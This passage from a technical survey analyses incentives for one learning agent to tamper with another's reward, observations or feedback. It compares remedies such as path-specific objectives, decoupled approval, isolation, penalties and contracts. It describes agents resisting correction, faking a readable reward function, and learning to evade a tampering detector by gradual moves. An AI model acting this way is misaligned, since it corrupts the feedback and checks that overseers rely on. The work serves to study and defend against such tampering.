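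The protection also depends on what counts as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designers treated its effect as a change in the state of the world. Similarly, if T adapts during M's episode, as the frozen agent did in Weis and colleagues' experiment, T's response becomes part of M's environment, and Q-learning could learn to exploit it.

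Designers can create this incentive simply by lengthening the period over which M maximises its reward. Both players in ShapeLLM used the same reinforcement learning method, but T maximised its reward over one episode and M over five, with T learning between episodes. M also received a summary of past play, but when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar summary within each episode, it did not learn to shape its opponent.

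## Designs that remove the incentive

A single agent has less to gain from changing its own later reward function if it judges the future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$ of an episode with $m$ steps, such an agent replaces the standard objective on the left with the one on the right:

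$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k).$$

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, stepping on a parameter tile changes the rewards the agent receives later, but not the score its current reward function gives to a future board. The agent therefore gains nothing by making its later reward function give higher rewards.

This design does not stop M from tampering with T. It keeps the function that M uses to judge the future fixed, but T's reward function is part of that future. In the reward-parameter game, M's own reward function never changes, so M already optimises its current one. If T responds to its parameter, M still gets 2 by tampering and 1 by leaving T alone.

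### An agent and its later selves

Even for one agent of this kind, Everitt and colleagues need a multi-agent diagram, with a separate player at each step. It contains the path

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^R_2 \dashrightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R^1_3,$$

where $R^1_3$ is the reward at step 3 as judged by the reward function at step 1.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the agent's only incentive regarding its later reward function is to preserve it. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will change. It must score only the state of the world, not the later reward parameters.

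If we replace the later self with T, the path is the same, but M may want to change the reward function at the end of it rather than preserve it. Suppose M values each rock in the goal area at 1 and each diamond at −1, while T's reward function has the opposite values. T can bring in three objects. If M leaves T alone, T brings three diamonds, worth −3 to M. If M reverses T's parameters, T brings three rocks, worth 3 to M. M would have no such reason to alter its own later self, which starts out with the same goal as M and would bring rocks anyway.

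An agent can also plan as if its present self would choose all its later actions. Its objective then excludes effects that occur through its later reward function. Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal agent of this kind in the rocks-and-diamonds world gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the parameter tiles. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave this way, while some variants of Sarsa may take later changes into account and so resist correction.

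### Reward functions that others can read

The privacy assumption can fail when several agents interact. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose reward function is not private may want to change that function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

Suppose M needs T's help with a heavy parcel and promises to help T in return. By its present reward function, M gets 5 if T helps and M breaks its promise, 3 if both help, and 1 if T refuses. T can read M's reward function and helps only if that function rewards M for keeping the promise. M then gets 3 if it rewrites its later function to reward keeping the promise, and 1 if it doesn't. Current-reward-function optimisation therefore gives M a reason to change its reward function. This reason remains even if M plans as if its present self controlled its later actions, because T responds to the function itself.

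A readable reward function is also part of what T observes. If M can display one function while following another, M gets 5. Keeping the function secret would prevent both kinds of change, but T would then have no reason to trust M, and M would get only 1.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses the incentives that users may have to manipulate their own learning agents in games, and notes that the outcome may leave other players worse off. For example, a buyer might understate to their bargaining agent how much they want a house, so that the agent holds out for a lower price.

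### Four ways to break the path

Remedies for tampering with another agent can act at different points between M's decision and M's utility. The table shows these remedies applied to the versions of the reward-parameter game in which T responds to its parameter.

| Design | What it changes | M gets by tampering | M gets by leaving T alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Isolate T's channel | M cannot reach the parameter | Not possible | 1 |
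| M's objective ignores T's response | M scores its actions as if T still played A | 0 (as scored) | 1 |
| M cannot influence what T learns | T plays A whatever M does | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty $f$ for tampering | M's payoff | $2 - f$ | 1 |

Most of these designs reduce M's payoff from 2 to 1. T's designer may be able to isolate T or change how T learns without anyone else's agreement. But if M's designer cares only about M's payoff, they have no reason to give M an objective that ignores T's response unless a rule or agreement requires it.

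### Isolating the channel

T's designer can store the reward function on hardware that M cannot reach, accept only signed updates, and keep T's sensors away from other agents. These measures work whatever M's goal is and however M learns, as long as they block every way for M to tamper with T's reward or observations. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

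Complete isolation also prevents correction. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, sealing off the parameters would leave the mistaken initial function in place, and the agent would gather rocks for the whole episode. The designer can leave one route open for the user, but M can then try to influence the user instead.

Isolating a trainer is harder still, because she has to see what T does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) considers how a language model might manipulate a person into giving it better feedback, and suggests having one person interact with the model while another evaluates it. The same arrangement could protect T's feedback when M can talk to the person who works with T, but only if M can't also reach the evaluator.

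Isolation can also block influence that benefits everyone. In the Escape Room, for example, Yang and colleagues' agents succeeded only because they could reward each other. A designer can keep this benefit by giving T a separate input for rewards from other agents and protecting everything else.

M may even prefer isolation, as in the sensor game, where its payoff rose after it gave up the ability to tamper. M would not prefer isolation in the reward-parameter game, because there it reduces M's payoff from 2 to 1.

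### Objectives that ignore the target's response

M's designer can change how M evaluates its own actions instead of keeping M away from the channel. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the environment into a robust part and a "delicate" part, $Z$. It is hard to write a good reward for the delicate part, and deliberate action can easily harm it. The paper's agent counts the effects of its actions on its reward, except those that pass through $Z$.

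To calculate this objective, the designer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and estimates the value $Z_{\bar a}$ that the delicate part would take under it. The agent then scores each possible action $a$ as

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The agent's choice doesn't affect $Z_{\bar a}$, so the agent cannot raise its score by influencing $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues treat current-reward-function optimisation as a special case in which the agent holds its own reward function at its present value. The natural extension to two agents is for M to hold T's reward function at its present value too.

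In the reward-parameter game, $Z$ is T's parameter and the default is to leave it alone. M therefore calculates its score as if T played A. Tampering scores 1 − 1 = 0 and not tampering scores 1, so M does not tamper.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, and the agent plans as if the person stays on the path, the short path scores 0 even after a push, so the agent takes the long path.

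Their second test simulates a system that recommends articles to 10 types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. The researchers wanted the system to gain loyal users by making good recommendations, not by changing their preferences. They tried three ways to estimate how preferences would evolve by default: simulating a random recommendation policy, assuming a simple rule for how preferences change, and keeping preferences at their initial values. All three reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time.

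The method requires a good model of what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers generally cannot identify such effects over more than one time step from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. For M, the simulation would have to include T, and M's designer would also have to know which parts of the environment belong to T's channel.

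Planning as if T's policy were fixed removes M's incentive to tamper if T trains on its rewards without seeing its parameter. Holding T's policy at "play A" then gives M 0 for tampering and 1 for not tampering. But if T sees the parameter, its policy is to match it, so tampering changes T's action without changing its policy, and M still expects 2 from tampering. In that case, M's designer has to fix T's action, or the parameter T responds to, when calculating M's score.

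An M that ignores all of T's responses also loses the benefits of communication. Suppose M can warn T that a bridge is closed. Sending the warning reduces M's reward by 1, but T's detour would keep a road clear for M, which adds 3. M would gain 2 overall, but if it ignores T's response, it calculates a loss of 1 and stays silent. The same calculation would stop M from teaching T, or from rewarding T for pulling the lever in the Escape Room.

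A path-specific objective can partly avoid this drawback by excluding only effects that pass through T's reward parameter, while counting effects that pass through messages. But M can then gain from false messages as well as true ones. The diagram uses the same arrow for both, so the designer needs some other way to tell them apart.

### Learning that M cannot steer

T's designer can also try to make what T learns independent of M's actions. Most work on this idea tries to stop an agent from influencing its own reward learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

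In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the first answer as its goal. Collecting money earns 10 under the banker goal, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal, and each move subtracts 0.1. If both parents would say "doctor", a standard agent in the child's place avoids asking either. It remains undecided and takes the money, which it values at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although this earns −0.1 under the correct goal of becoming a doctor.

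Armstrong and colleagues repair the process by having the agent learn what it would have been told if it had followed a fixed default policy. If the default is to go straight to the mother, the repaired agent predicts her answer, goes to the stethoscope and gets 0.9. When each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 but gets 2.45 if the mother's answer defines the correct goal. The repaired agent asks the mother and gets 5.0.

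This protection doesn't cover influence by M, because M is part of T's environment. Suppose M persuades the mother to say "banker" before T acts. Under T's default policy, T would still ask her and get the answer "banker". M has then influenced the learning process, even though it is uninfluenceable by T. To exclude M's influence, T has to work out what the mother would have said if neither agent had interfered.

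Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's policy can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. In their example, a coin toss decides which side a chess player takes, and the player is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can switch the reward to the other side's victory without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the player is now rewarded for losing. An opponent that could make this switch for T would win easily. Keeping T's average reward function unchanged therefore gives T little protection from M.

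The counterfactual approach works in the reward-parameter game if T optimises the parameter it would have had without M's interference. T then plays A whatever M does, and M gets 0 by tampering and 1 by leaving the parameter alone. T needs a reliable way to estimate that parameter, for example from records made before M arrived. Another drawback, which Everitt and colleagues point out, is that an agent of this kind may ignore a genuine correction if its user would not have made it in the counterfactual case.

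#### Treating feedback as evidence

An agent that uses direct learning, as in the assistance game, tries to optimise the intended reward itself and treats feedback only as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to those for current-reward-function optimisation, such an agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. T may therefore have a reason to protect its trainer from M.

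In the reward-parameter game, T will ignore an edited parameter if it already knows its designer wants A. If T isn't sure, the parameter is like a sensor that M can falsify. If the designer wants A with probability 0.7 and M knows which action the designer wants, the payoffs are the same as in the sensor game, where T did badly if it trusted every reading.

T therefore needs an accurate model of how M tampers and how often. Everitt and colleagues note that T can't learn the relationship between feedback and intended reward from data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer has to specify this relationship. Designers often assume that the user acts roughly rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe corrupted feedback. If the designer overestimates tampering, T may reject honest corrections.

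Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard in which the agent plans for what it expects to learn but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. The user can then replace a faulty process without resistance from the agent. This matters because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But the safeguard doesn't stop M from making the change instead of the user.

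#### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action on which it gets feedback. At each step, the agent draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the same policy. It carries out $a$, but the supervisor gives her approval rating for $k$, and training makes the agent more or less likely to choose $k$ accordingly. If $a$ corrupts the feedback, it corrupts the rating of an independently chosen query, so training does not specifically reinforce $a$.

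Their proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount $c$ to the feedback whatever the query. With $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero, so corruption has no effect on the average update.

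Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by moving a block. The approval signal came from another agent trained on the true rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
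| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval agents without decoupling tampered less than the standard learner because they considered only the approval for their next action. They moved blocks they came across but did not go looking for them. The 6% for the agent trained on the true rewards is the rate at which an agent disturbed the blocks with nothing to gain.

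Decoupled approval protects T from some tampering by M. Suppose M adds 10 to T's feedback whenever T actually plays B. An ordinary learner gets 1 for A and 10 for B, so it learns to play B. If T uses decoupled approval and plays B with probability $p$, the bonus adds $10p$ on average to the feedback on either query. Feedback on A is still 1 higher on average than feedback on B, so T learns to play A.

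The protection fails if M can see which action the feedback concerns. In the reward-parameter game, M's edit gives 1 to every query about B and 0 to every query about A, so T learns to play B. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume accurate approval, which may be harder to give for an action the agent doesn't carry out, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences.

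#### Limiting the effect of false feedback

Other methods assume that some feedback will be false and try to limit its effect on what T learns. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study data on each agent's preferences between trajectories, where someone may have arbitrarily corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples. One of their settings assumes that the clean data sufficiently represent every policy of interest. In the condition $g\,\Delta > c$, a robust method reduces $\Delta$, the change in T's behaviour that M can produce, but M may still have an incentive to tamper if its gain $g$ is large.

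Removing labelers' incentive to misreport can make the learned policy worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that fully removes this incentive must, in the worst case, produce a policy that performs $k$ times worse than the optimal one, where $k$ is the number of labelers.

### Belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to address observation tampering by having the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A predictive model summarises the agent's past actions and observations as a belief state $B_t$, and the agent receives $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$. If the agent tapes a fake diamond over its lens, that action is part of the history the model uses, so the agent's beliefs can stay accurate and the fake diamond brings no reward.

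Basing reward on the agent's beliefs can leave an incentive to tamper with the beliefs themselves. Suppose one predictive model represents "90% likely to be state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the earlier model would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its predictive model and resist training that would improve it. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if the agent plans as if its current model and policy would continue, provided its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function also has to interpret the belief states correctly.

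None of this removes M's incentive to mislead T. T has no record of what M did to its camera, so it may take a false image as true. M's gain follows the path

$$D_M \rightarrow O_T \rightarrow B_T \dashrightarrow D_T \rightarrow R_M,$$

which does not depend on how T calculates its reward. If T is still learning, the false belief also gives it the wrong reward, so M may change T's later policy as well.

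The problem also arises when the intended reward depends on what a person believes. Suppose a user wants a factory to stay profitable and will accept more pollution if she thinks it is harmless. An assistant that learns her wishes directly can gain by persuading her that the pollution is harmless, because this changes the reward it is trying to learn. Assuming that the intended reward is fixed leaves this incentive out of the analysis.

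The designer of her assistant could use each round of her feedback only to train a new assistant, so the old one gains no reward from the beliefs it changed. This doesn't deter M if M benefits from what the new assistant does.

### Penalties, shared rewards and contracts

Designers can leave all the causal paths in place and change what M gains from them. In the reward-parameter game, M gets 2 by tampering and 1 otherwise, so any penalty above 1 removes the incentive to tamper. If an overseer detects tampering with probability $d$, the penalty has to exceed $1/d$. With a 10% chance of detection, M must expect a penalty of more than 10 if caught.

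A fine that M pays only once has to exceed its total gain from tampering. If M tampers in each of 100 episodes and T needs 10 episodes to switch to B, M gets 2 × 90 = 180 instead of 100, so a single fine would have to exceed 80. A fine in every episode would only need to exceed 0.8.

Detection may become less reliable when agents train against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, added a penalty based on its predictions, and ended the episode when the predicted probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector had caught every episode with tampering by a separate standard agent. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. It tampered in 84% of episodes overall, compared with 78% for the standard agent. In Byrd's simulated stock market, by contrast, a reward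 adjustment based on a trained recognizer stopped an agent from spoofing.

M's designer could also give M $w$ times the reward that T's designer intended T to earn. M would then get $2 + 0 = 2$ by tampering and $1 + w$ by leaving T alone, so M does better by leaving T alone only if $w$ is above 1. Each unit of T's intended reward has to count for more than a unit of M's own because tampering raises M's own reward by 1 and lowers T's intended reward by 1.

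Sharing T's received reward with M would not remove M's incentive to tamper. T receives 1 whether it plays A with the original parameter or B with the altered one, so M would get $2 + w$ by tampering and $1 + w$ otherwise. If M could also change T's reward function to give higher rewards, sharing the received reward would give M another reason to do so. The shared value prior avoids this problem because it changes what M believes about people's preferences rather than adding T's received reward to M's objective.

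A contract can give M a legitimate way to get what it wants. Suppose M offers T's owner 1.5 to have T play B. M gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the owner gets 1.5 instead of the 1 that T would earn by playing A. Both do better than they would without a contract or tampering. M would still prefer to tamper and get 2, but now a penalty above 0.5 is enough to deter it. Any payment $p$ between 1 and 2 benefits both sides and reduces the required penalty to just above $p - 1$.

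Paying M not to tamper is less promising because, in this game, M would want more than 1, while T's owner would lose only 1 from tampering. Payments would also give other agents a reason to acquire the ability to tamper, so they could demand payment too.

The payment system also needs protection. *PIMbot* describes one robot that ignores the payments it receives and pursues only its own reward, and another that sends payments large enough to overwhelm the rest of the recipient's reward. A contract therefore has to specify what payments mean, and somebody has to enforce it.

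### Removing the incentive without preventing the act

An agent may still tamper when it gains nothing through T's response. For example, the warehouse robot that covers a shared camera would still gain 3 from covering it if the robot ignored T's response.

Tampering can also be a side effect of an ordinary task. Suppose M's shortest route crosses a tile that sets T's parameter to B. As before, crossing reduces M's reward by 1, and T's action adds 1 or 3 to it. The only other route reduces M's reward by 2. An M that ignores T's response scores 1 − 1 = 0 for crossing and 1 − 2 = −1 for the longer route. It therefore crosses the tile, although its objective does not reward changing T.

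Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a system that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart under pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate part of the environment makes an agent safe only if that part is stable, and they consider stability hard to prove.

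The recommender experiment was unstable by design. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Accurate recommendations showed users the same topics more often, which changed their preferences faster. The path-specific objective reduced this drift but couldn't stop it.

An agent without an incentive to tamper may still take advantage of tampering that has already happened. In a version of the ice-cream game where the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then deliberately takes the short path, and its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. Similarly, if T's parameter changed by accident, M could base its plans on T's new behaviour and would have no reason to report the fault.

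Preventing the act therefore requires a barrier or a penalty as well, though the penalty can be smaller. An ordinary M gets 3 − 1 = 2 by crossing T's tile and 1 − 2 = −1 by taking the longer way, so only a penalty above 3 would stop it from crossing. If M ignores T's response, the difference between the two routes is 1, so any penalty above 1 is enough.
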